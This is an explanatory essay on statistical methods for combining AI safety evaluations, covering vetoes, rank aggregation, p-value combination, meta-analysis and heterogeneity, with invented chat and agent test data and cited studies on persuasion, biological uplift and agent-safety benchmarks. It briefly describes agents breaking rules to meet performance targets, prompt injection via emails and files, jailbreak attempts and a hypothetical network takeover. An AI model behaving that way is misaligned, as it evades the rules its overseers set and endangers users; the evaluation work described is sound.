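Bushman and Wang recommend using vote counts alone only when no effect size can be calculated from any of the studies. All eight tests have effect sizes, so a developer with these data has no reason to rely on a count alone.

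### One failure as a veto

A veto rule has the opposite fault to a majority rule. If a safe model takes 30 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

With eight tests, the chance of a false alarm is 34%. A developer that ran only the three tests it was most confident about would face a 14% chance, so the rule penalises developers for testing more.

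In the invented data, whether a veto blocks the new model depends on whether the developer uses a one-sided or two-sided standard for significance. No test is significant by the usual two-sided standard, which applies to differences in either direction. But a developer concerned only about deterioration might use a one-sided standard, with a threshold of 1.645 standard errors. Agent 2 and Agent 4 both exceed that threshold, and either alone would block the release.

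A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes each test much less sensitive. Suppose only one of 30 tests covers a real problem, and it has a 30% chance of detecting that problem without the correction. With the correction, the chance falls to about 4%.

Repeating any test that raises an alarm is often better. If the veto applies only when an independent repeat also fails, the chance that 30 tests block a safe model falls from 79% to about 7%. A problem that one run detects 80% of the time would still trigger the veto 64% of the time. Repetition removes only chance errors, so a grader's consistent mistakes would remain.

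A veto is the right rule when one confirmed failure refutes the claim, as when a developer claims that its model cannot take over a hardened network. A model that took over one of 30 simulated networks would pass 97% of the tests, but the claim would still be false. False alarms are also unlikely, because evaluators can confirm a takeover from the logs. If each of the 30 tests had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the veto would wrongly flag a model only 3% of the time.

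The same reasoning applies to failures so severe that a single occurrence in use would be unacceptable, but not to ordinary rates of misbehaviour. Almost any assistant will comply with some request it should have refused, so a veto on any such failure would block almost every model, including the predecessor already in use.

### Averaging ranks

Developers and researchers who compare many models often rank them on each task and then combine the ranks. In Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, each task is a voter and each model a candidate. This allows them to apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

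- It gives a consistent ranking for every possible set of votes.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two.

Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each model wins. Win rates violate the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, then add a fourth model, D.

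| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after adding D |
|---:|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has seven. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six, so adding D puts B ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives A 17 wins, an error that does not affect the order.) The order of A and B on each task stays the same. A developer that publishes win rates could therefore change which of two models looks safer by choosing which other models to include.

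Zhang and Hardt then measured how far real rankings could move. For 11 benchmarks that combine ranks, they added weaker models and checked how the order of the top fifth changed. For seven that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. In both groups, the overall ranking was less stable when the tasks disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for ranks. The changes reversed the order of at most 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, but 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

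These are worst cases that an algorithm searched for, so ordinary changes would usually do less. The paper also assumes that the changes to averaged scores are irrelevant, which is debatable. Randomising 90% of a task's answers shrinks the gaps between models on that task by 90%, which affects the ranking in the same way as cutting the task's weight to a tenth. For averaged scores, the experiment therefore mainly shows that the ranking depends on the weights. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) varied the weights directly on the leaderboard's second version, which has six benchmarks and 4,576 models. The top model changed in 38% of random weightings. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

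Comparing models two at a time, with the majority of tasks deciding each pair, keeps added models from changing the order of A and B. But the results can form a cycle. In the nine-task example, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so no model wins overall.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such circles in results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They treated measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length as voters. They found at least one circle of three models in 51 subjects, and in 44 subjects they could reverse the order of two models by adding another. Because they searched for these cases, the counts show that the problems can occur in most subjects, not that they are common. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of 198,702 combinations of a subject, a small set of models and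 a set of measures, compared with 67% for random rankings.

The result depended on how similar the measures were. With three measures of accuracy, the order was always consistent, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent 81% of the time. A set of safety evaluations is more like the second case, particularly if it includes a measure of helpfulness, which may favour the models that refuse least.

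Gordienko and colleagues also identify patterns of votes that rule out circles. In one, the models can be placed along a line, for example from small to large, and each measure ranks one point on the line highest and models lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then always gives a consistent order. When no such pattern holds, they advise checking the majority results directly, then looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, 40 gave a complete ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

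Circles cannot arise when a developer is choosing only between a new model and its predecessor. But majority voting then just counts how many evaluations favor each model, and in the invented data that count is a tie. Ranks also show only which models did better than others, so even the best of five models may be too dangerous to release.

### Combining p-values

Combining p-values is a middle option between counting results and averaging effect sizes. It uses the strength of the evidence in each test but not the size of the difference. McKenzie and Brennan accept it when studies report little more than p-values and directions, or when the studies differ in their outcomes and statistical tests.

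The p-values must all be one-sided in the same direction. Here, each is the probability of a result at least as unfavourable to the new model as the one observed, if the two models were equal. The z-score is the log odds ratio divided by its standard error.

| Test | z-score | One-sided p-value for "worse" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat 1 | −1.2 | 0.885 |
| Chat 2 | −0.8 | 0.788 |
| Chat 3 | −1.6 | 0.945 |
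| Chat 4 | −1.2 | 0.885 |
| Agent 1 | 1.6 | 0.055 |
| Agent 2 | 1.8 | 0.036 |
| Agent 3 | 1.2 | 0.115 |
| Agent 4 | 1.8 | 0.036 |

The statistician Ronald Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the *k* p-values:

$$X^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i \approx 24.5$$

If the models are equal on every test and the tests are independent, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, here 16. Its average would be 16, and it would reach 24.5 or more about 8% of the time.

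Stouffer's method, named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, adds up the z-scores instead:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i = \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.57$$

A value this high or higher would occur about 29% of the time if the models were equal.

Fisher's method checks whether the new model is worse on at least one test, while Stouffer's checks whether the evidence leans towards "worse" on balance. In Fisher's method, Agent 2 contributes 6.7 to the statistic and Chat 3, the new model's best result, contributes 0.1, so good results do little to offset bad ones. In Stouffer's method, Agent 2's 1.8 and Chat 3's −1.6 nearly cancel. If one test had *p* = 0.0001 and seven had *p* = 0.5, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of 0.03 and Stouffer's would give 0.09.

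A developer who would hold the model back if any one kind of behaviour had worsened should therefore use Fisher's method. Stouffer's method comes closer to testing the claim about the assistant's overall rate of unsafe behaviour, but only if the tests reflect how people use the assistant. Neither method estimates how much worse the model might be, and a p-value of 0.08 does not mean there is an 8% chance that the models are equal. Both methods also overstate the evidence if the tests overlap.

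Stouffer's total also hides a difference between the agent tests and the chat tests. For the four agent tests, *Z* is 3.2. If the models were equal, a value at least that high would occur less than once in a thousand times, even though none of the four tests is significant on its own by the usual two-sided standard. For the four chat tests, *Z* is −2.4, which is fairly strong evidence in the new model's favour.

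The result also depends on how much weight each test gets. The chat tests have half the standard error of the agent tests, and Stouffer's method can account for this by weighting each z-score by the test's precision (one divided by the standard error) instead of weighting all tests equally. This changes *Z* from 0.57 to −0.72, so the same eight tests now weakly suggest that the new model is safer.

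## Pooling effect sizes

Pooling estimates how much safer or less safe the new model is, which neither of Stouffer's two scores for the eight tests does. The evaluator converts each test's result to an effect size, then averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers call a review that combines studies this way a meta-analysis.

### Choosing the comparison

Every effect size is a comparison with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. The eight tests compare a new model with its predecessor. An uplift trial could compare people using a model with people using either a rival model or only a search engine.

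In the trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices worked on a hypothetical biological attack plan with an early version of the Beam model, and ten did so with a rival, Kimi K3. This comparison suits a developer who wants to know how much its release would add to the help already available. But if both models helped novices a great deal, the difference between them could still be zero. Averaging this result with one from a trial whose control group had only the internet would combine estimates of two different effects. The report describes its result as not statistically significant, but with ten people in each group, only a very large difference could have reached significance.

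### Converting results to one scale

Suppose the new model behaves unsafely in *a* trials of a test and safely in *b*, and the old model unsafely in *c* and safely in *d*. The log odds ratio and its standard error are

$$y = \ln\frac{ad}{bc}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}$$

If one of the counts is zero, the formulas fail. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to all four. For an old model with 4 unsafe outcomes in 200 trials and a new model with none, this gives a log odds ratio of −2.22 and a standard error of 1.49. Adding 0.1 instead would give −3.73 and 3.20, so the answer depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. One such test does little damage to an average because its large standard error gives it little weight. When many tests have few unsafe outcomes, the Mantel–Haenszel method is safer. It adds up the counts across tests before forming a ratio:

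$$OR_{MH} = \frac{\sum a_i d_i / N_i}{\sum b_i c_i / N_i}$$

Here *N* is the total number of trials in a test. A test in which neither model misbehaved adds nothing to either sum, because it carries no information about the ratio of the two rates.

Some tests produce scores instead of counts, such as a grader's rating of how harmful each answer is. For these, the usual effect size is the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation *s* of scores within the groups. With a small-sample correction, it is called Hedges' *g*, after the same Hedges who criticised vote counting:

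$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_0)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0}{s}, \qquad SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0}{n_1 n_0}+\frac{g^2}{2(n_1+n_0)}}$$

If 100 answers from the new model average 3.4 for harmfulness, 100 from the old model average 3.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then *g* is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.14. Multiplying both by π/√3 (about 1.81) gives a log odds ratio of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.26. This conversion assumes that every yes-or-no result comes from applying a cut-off to an underlying continuous score with a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

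Dividing by the standard deviation can make a test with very uniform prompts appear to show a larger effect than one with varied prompts. If the answers had varied half as much, the same gap of 0.4 points would have given a *g* of 0.40.

Researchers sometimes choose a scale to suit their subject. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled 32 estimates of how much a warning reduces AI's influence on political views, drawn from two experiments with 3,208 people. It expressed each estimate as a percentage of the change in views among people who got no warning. A warning that prevents one point of change counts as a 50% reduction if unwarned people's views changed by two points, but 10% if they changed by ten. This makes issues with different baselines easier to compare, but the percentages become erratic when unwarned people's views hardly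 changed. Those views changed by 8.4 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

### One average from eight tests

The simplest pooling method is the common-effect model. It assumes that every test estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. Each test's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error (the inverse variance), and the pooled estimate is the weighted average:

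$$w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}, \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

If the tests are independent and the assumption holds, no other weighted average has a smaller random error.

| Test | Log odds ratio | Weight | Share of weight | Weight × log odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat 1 | −0.3 | 16 | 20% | −4.8 |
| Chat 2 | −0.2 | 16 | 20% | −3.2 |
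| Chat 3 | −0.4 | 16 | 20% | −6.4 |
| Chat 4 | −0.3 | 16 | 20% | −4.8 |
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 5% | 3.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 4 | 5% | 3.6 |
| Agent 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 5% | 2.4 |
| Agent 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 5% | 3.6 |
| Total | | 80 | 100% | −6.4 |

The pooled log odds ratio is −6.4/80 = −0.08. Its standard error is 1/√80, or 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.14. The corresponding odds ratio is 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.15. If the old model behaved unsafely in 10% of trials, the new one would do so in about 9.3%, and plausibly anywhere from 7.6% to 11.3%. Dividing −0.08 by its standard error gives −0.72, the same as the precision-weighted Stouffer score.

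The interval excludes the results of all four agent tests, and no test gave a value close to −0.08. The result still looks good for the developer because the interval is less than half as wide as that of any single test and seems to rule out a large change in either direction. The interval is narrow because the model treats the gap between chat and agent results as chance variation, which averaging removes.

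The estimate also depends on how the developer divided its testing effort. Suppose it had run four times as many agent trials and found the same rates. The agent tests would then have a standard error of 0.25, like the chat tests, and the pooled log odds ratio would be 0.25, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.42. The developer would report a significant deterioration instead of no change, although none of the eight results had changed. If all eight tests shared one true effect, dividing the trials differently would change the average's precision but would shift the average only by chance.

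Chat tests get 80% of the weight because their results are more precise, regardless of how much people use the assistant for chat. If agent tasks make up half of its work, the pooled figure is a poor estimate of its overall safety, whatever the reason the two kinds of test disagree.

### When results share a scale

The eight log odds ratios at least compare the same two models, and a positive number always means that the new one is worse. Many sets of evaluations have less in common. Suppose a new model scores half a standard deviation higher than the old one on a virology quiz, refuses harmful requests more often by the same standardized amount, and helps people write attack plans that experts rate the same as before. More knowledge raises the risk and more refusals lower it, so the average is zero, which would suggest no change even though the model knows more and refuses more.

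Most red-team studies report an attack success rate, so these rates seem more promising to pool. However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons between them are often unsound. It sets two conditions for a sound comparison: the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

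Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first problem is a study that compared two attack methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each harmful request and graded the most promising one. For the second, they collected only one response to each request. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap may be due more to the number of attempts than to the method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two drugs using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

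Even when each test gives both models the same number of attempts, pooling is still a problem because two tests of the same pair of models can have very different true effects just because one allows more attempts. If one model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and another 2%, the log odds ratio is 0.70 for a single attempt. For at least one success in 100 attempts, the rates become 63% and 87%, and the log odds ratio is 1.33.

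The second condition, measurement validity, can fail because of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests includes questions about how to use adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests on political activities. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger.

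Validity can also fail because of the grader. The measured rate depends on how many real successes the grader catches (its true positive rate, TPR) and how many failures it wrongly counts as successes (its false positive rate, FPR):

$$\text{measured rate} = TPR \times \text{true rate} + FPR \times (1-\text{true rate})$$

In the paper's example, the true attack success rate is 50% on both systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, the grader catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The resulting log odds ratio is 0.57, close to that of Agent 3 in the invented data, and it would be statistically significant with 200 trials per system. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates on each system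 can solve the equation for the true rate and recover 50% for both. Few evaluators can do this, because jailbreak studies rarely report grader accuracy separately for each system.

Pooling effect sizes makes sense only if the tests compare the same two models, measure similar kinds of unsafe event, allow the same number of attempts and use a grader that is about equally accurate on both models. The chat tests, as a group, could plausibly meet these conditions. It is harder to argue that complying with a bad request and taking a harmful step with a software tool are the same kind of event.

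Some collections of evidence should not be pooled. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety available by June 14, 2026, on subjects from benchmark contamination to jailbreaks and governance. They calculated no pooled effect across incompatible outcomes, did not count votes, and avoided comparing numbers from papers whose protocols measured different quantities. They examined whether several studies found the same measurement problem under comparable conditions, whether later work narrowed or contradicted it, and which protocol details might explain disagreements. For each attack result, they recorded the target model, grader, access and number of attempts where the paper gave them.

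A narrative review was a reasonable choice for such a varied literature, but it doesn't estimate how large a problem is, and its conclusions depend more on the reviewers' judgment. Ulurmak and Kurban list independent duplicate screening for future updates. The decision not to pool all 373 studies also leaves open whether a few with matching models and protocols could be meaningfully averaged.

### What researchers have pooled

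Persuasion is one of the few AI risks with enough experiments for meta-analysis. In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI about as persuasive as people overall. The AI in these experiments included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and the outcomes ranged from perceptions to behaviour.

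Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, applied much narrower criteria and included seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 effect sizes. The studies measured persuasion on five-point scales, on 101-point scales and as the share of people who complied, so the authors converted all the results to Hedges' *g*. The pooled value was 0.02 in favour of AI (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, and the results varied far more than chance would explain.

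That average is a poor guide to newer systems. Five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in live text conversations. In their first study, AI moved people's views on UK policies 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1).

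The paper also pools three of its studies, with 16,088 conversations in all. These studies used the same scale and the same control, a chat with an AI about something non-political, so the individual conversations could be analysed together without standardizing the results. Conditions for pooling are seldom much better. Even so, a single number for "AI against humans" would hide that AI's advantage over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero when AI was limited to a human's message length and typing speed.

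Effect sizes also depend on time and setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot's covert arguments about universal basic income moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the study's estimate for a single persuasive conversation was 0.36. Although both results are in standard deviations, their simple average of 0.20 is not an accurate estimate for either situation.

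There is also evidence against treating persuasion as a single outcome. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, then eight persuasion strategies. AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points, but its effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across these conditions. A developer worried about manipulated votes or donations therefore cannot rely on a pooled effect on attitudes to estimate that risk.

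Biological uplift trials are scarcer, so researchers have pooled across the tasks within a trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not distinguish a large benefit from a large hindrance.

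Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks in the trial. It used partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each task towards the average of the others, most strongly where data are sparse. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. This result is more informative than the main outcome, and it suggests that very large uplift from the AI models tested was unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, five tasks are not many from which to estimate a typical one, and the AI models date from mid-2025. The researchers caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

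*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets, and those with AI did better on seven of the eight. The overall odds ratio was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%, although the paper describes the odds ratio as "4.16× more accurate".

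An evaluator should not average the 1.42 with the 4.16. The first is a ratio of rates and the second a ratio of odds. That mismatch can be fixed, but the first figure concerns physical laboratory work and the second concerns written answers and code. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different settings and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately. Averaging would also hide the contrast between the two trials, which is useful to a developer because it suggests that help with written tasks may not carry over to laboratory work.

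Amazon researchers kept their results separate for a similar reason. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 participants without expert knowledge write plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring range, both when people wrote a plan with AI from scratch and when they used AI to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

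In at least one domain, writing with AI and revising with AI produced significant changes in opposite directions, so averaging them would have partly cancelled them out. Pooling the four domains could also have weakened the one clear warning. But because the domains were analysed separately, with about 45 people in most groups and a requirement to pass both comparisons, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in the other three.

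### Weighting by quality

Inverse-variance weights reflect only random error, so a huge test with a bad grader gets more weight than a small test with careful human grading. Multiplying each test's weight by a quality score may seem to fix this.

The scores are arbitrary and can determine the answer. An evaluator who values realism might score the agent tests 1 and the chat tests 0.5, which changes the pooled log odds ratio from −0.08 to 0.07. Lowering the chat tests' score to 0.25 raises the pooled log odds ratio to 0.25. Another evaluator who distrusts the agent tests' simulated tools could score them 0.5 and the chat tests 1, which gives −0.18. A single score also has to trade off faults that have no common unit, such as an unrealistic setting and an unreliable grader. If the score includes sample size, it penalises small tests twice.

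Quality weights can reduce bias in the pooled estimate when the high-scoring tests are less biased, but they do not correct the bias in any individual test. In the grader example, two equally safe systems appeared to differ by a log odds ratio of 0.57, and halving that test's weight would not change that result.

Exclusion rules are cruder but easier to check. Hölbling and colleagues required a direct comparison between AI and human messages, independent observations, a measure of persuasion and enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Of the 49 papers they read in full, they excluded 38 for their design and four for missing data. Readers can see each rule and disagree with it, although strict rules may leave little to pool. Evaluators should set the rules before seeing the results. In the invented data, a reasonable-sounding rule against standard errors above 0.4 would remove all four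 agent tests. The pooled log odds ratio would then be −0.30, with an interval from −0.54 to −0.06, and the new model would look clearly safer.

When an evaluator can estimate a bias, adjusting for it directly is better than down-weighting the test. If *b* is the estimated bias and *s_b* the uncertainty about it, the adjusted result and standard error are

$$y^* = y - b, \qquad SE^* = \sqrt{SE^2 + s_b^2}$$

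Suppose human experts re-mark a sample of answers in the grader example and estimate that the grader's errors add 0.57 to the log odds ratio, with a standard error of 0.30. With 200 trials per system, the original standard error is 0.20. The adjusted log odds ratio is zero with a standard error of 0.36, and the test's weight falls from about 24 to 8. The test loses weight because its bias is uncertain, and the size of the loss is calculated from the bias estimate rather than a quality score. If nobody has re-marked any answers, the evaluator has to choose *b* and its uncertainty by judgment, but both are in the same units as the result, so a reader who disagrees can substitute other values and recalculate. If the same grader marks several tests, an error in *b* affects all of them, so the evaluator can no longer pool the adjusted results as if they were independent.

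## When evaluations disagree

The common-effect average of −0.08 assumes that all eight invented tests share one true effect, but the gap between the chat and agent results suggests at least two. Statisticians call such differences heterogeneity when they are larger than random error would produce.

### Measuring the disagreement

The oldest check for heterogeneity is Cochran's *Q*, which the statistician William Cochran described in 1954. It takes each test's distance from the common-effect average, squares it, multiplies it by the test's weight and adds up the results:

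$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \hat\theta)^2$$

If *k* tests differ only by chance, *Q* averages *k* − 1, its degrees of freedom. In the invented data the chat tests contribute 3.4 and the agent tests 12.6, so *Q* is 16.0 on 7 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 2.5% of the time.

A low *Q* is weak evidence that tests agree, because *Q* can be low despite a large difference when the tests are few and small. Suppose the developer had run half as many agent trials and found the same log odds ratios. *Q* would fall to 9.0, a value that chance would match or exceed 25% of the time, even though the gap between chat and agent results would be as wide as before. An evaluator should therefore not use the common-effect average just because *Q* is not significant.

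*I*² turns *Q* into a percentage. It estimates how much of the variation between the results comes from real differences:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q} = \frac{16.0-7}{16.0} \approx 56\%$$

*I*² depends on how large the tests are as well as how much they disagree, though people often read it as the size of the disagreement. It would be 23% with half as many agent trials and 82% with four times as many. Very large tests can have an *I*² above 90% even when their true effects differ too little to matter.

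The between-test variance, written τ², measures the size of the differences directly. The usual estimate, from the statisticians DerSimonian and Laird, is

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i} = \frac{9.05}{66.4} \approx 0.136$$

The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is 0.37 here on the log odds scale. A test whose true effect is one τ above the average has an odds ratio about 1.45 times the average.

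### The random-effects average

A random-effects model treats each test's true effect as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The result of test *i* is then the mean, plus a real deviation *u* for that test, plus random error *e*:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad w_i^* = \frac{1}{SE_i^2 + \hat\tau^2}$$

Adding τ² to every test's variance makes the weights more equal, because even a huge test provides only one draw from the curve. The chat tests' share of the weight falls from 80% to 66%. The weighted average becomes 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.43. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.08, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.54.

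This interval describes the average effect, and the effect in any one setting may lie well outside it. For that the evaluator needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar test is expected to fall:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu)^2} = 0.07 \pm 2.45\sqrt{0.136+0.033}$$

The multiplier comes from the *t* distribution, which accounts for the small number of tests. The resulting interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 1.1, or odds ratios from 0.4 to 2.9. In the next test, the new model's odds of unsafe behaviour could plausibly be less than half its predecessor's or nearly three times as high. A developer who reads only the average and its interval would not see how much the result could vary from test to test.

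The prediction interval is itself uncertain, because eight tests are too few to estimate τ precisely. A standard method (the *Q*-profile) gives a 95% interval for τ from about 0.02 to 1.15. If τ is 0.02, the tests practically share one effect, but if it is 1.15, the odds ratio could be nine times the average in some settings and a ninth of it in others. Switching to another common estimator, Paule–Mandel, gives a τ² of 0.20 and widens the prediction interval to between −1.1 and 1.3. The interval for the average is also too narrow when tests are few, and a frequently used correction, Hartung–Knapp, widens it to between −0.40 and 0.55.

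The bell curve fits badly here because it puts the most likely true effects near 0.07, where there are no results. The eight tests are also not a random sample of possible tests. Like a pass rate, the average depends on the mix of tests, so 0.07 describes this collection and is not an estimate of the assistant's safety.

### Separating chat from agent tests

The table shows what happens when the evaluator pools each kind of test separately.

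| Tests | Average log odds ratio | 95% interval | Odds ratio | *Q* within the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four chat tests | −0.30 | −0.55 to −0.05 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Four agent tests | 0.80 | 0.31 to 1.29 | 2.23 | 0.24 |

The new model is somewhat safer than its predecessor in chat, but its odds of taking a harmful step as an agent are about 2.2 times as high. Counting how many evaluations favored each model gave a four-to-four tie, and both overall averages were near zero, so none of the three methods revealed this difference between chat and agent use.

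The *Q* values within the two groups add up to 0.56, out of a total of 16.0. The remaining 15.5, nearly all of the disagreement, comes from the difference between the groups, which is 1.10 with an interval from 0.55 to 1.65. An evaluator should test that difference directly. A common mistake is to test each group separately and infer a difference when only one result is significant, which can easily happen when the groups have the same effect and one has fewer trials.

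The invented results agree more closely within the groups than real ones would. Agreement this close would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. An evaluator who sees it in real tests should check whether those tests share prompts.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of disagreement in real agent-safety benchmarks. They took twelve models and compared their scores on four of them:

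- AgentHarm, in which a user asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks (50 tasks per model).
- AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the emails, files or web pages that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection (50 cases in each of five simulated workspaces).
- InjecAgent, a second prompt-injection benchmark (50 cases).
- ODCV-Bench, which checks whether agents break rules to meet performance targets (40 scenarios in two versions, with 78 to 80 usable runs per model).

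Six of the twelve models show the pattern. Each figure is the rate of unsafe behaviour as the paper gives it.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
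| Llama 4 Maverick | missing | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 has the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on ODCV-Bench and ties for the worst on AgentDojo.

To measure agreement across all four, Li and colleagues used Kendall's *W*. The evaluator ranks *n* models on each of *m* benchmarks, adds up each model's ranks, and calculates *S*, the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their average:

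$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

If every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, *W* is 1. Unrelated rankings on four benchmarks give an average *W* of 0.25. Li and colleagues found a *W* of 0.10 (*p* = 0.94) for the eleven models with complete data, which shows no sign of agreement. After correcting for the number of pairs, they found no significant correlation between any two benchmarks. Within AgentDojo, however, the rankings from four of the workspaces agreed closely, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was about 0.38 for the fifth workspace, which only five models finished. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark materially changes which models look safe.

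The experiment can't support much more than that, because a *W* near zero from eleven models is compatible with moderate agreement that better measurements would reveal. Ten of the eleven models score zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranks them, and three tie at the maximum score on AgentDojo. On AgentHarm, the interval for a score of 0.04 runs from 0.01 to 0.13 and overlaps the interval for 0.12, which runs from 0.06 to 0.24. The order of most models there could therefore be chance, and random ordering lowers *W* whatever the true level of agreement. GPT-5.4 also graded the AgentHarm answers, including its own, and Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score because of limits on access to the model.

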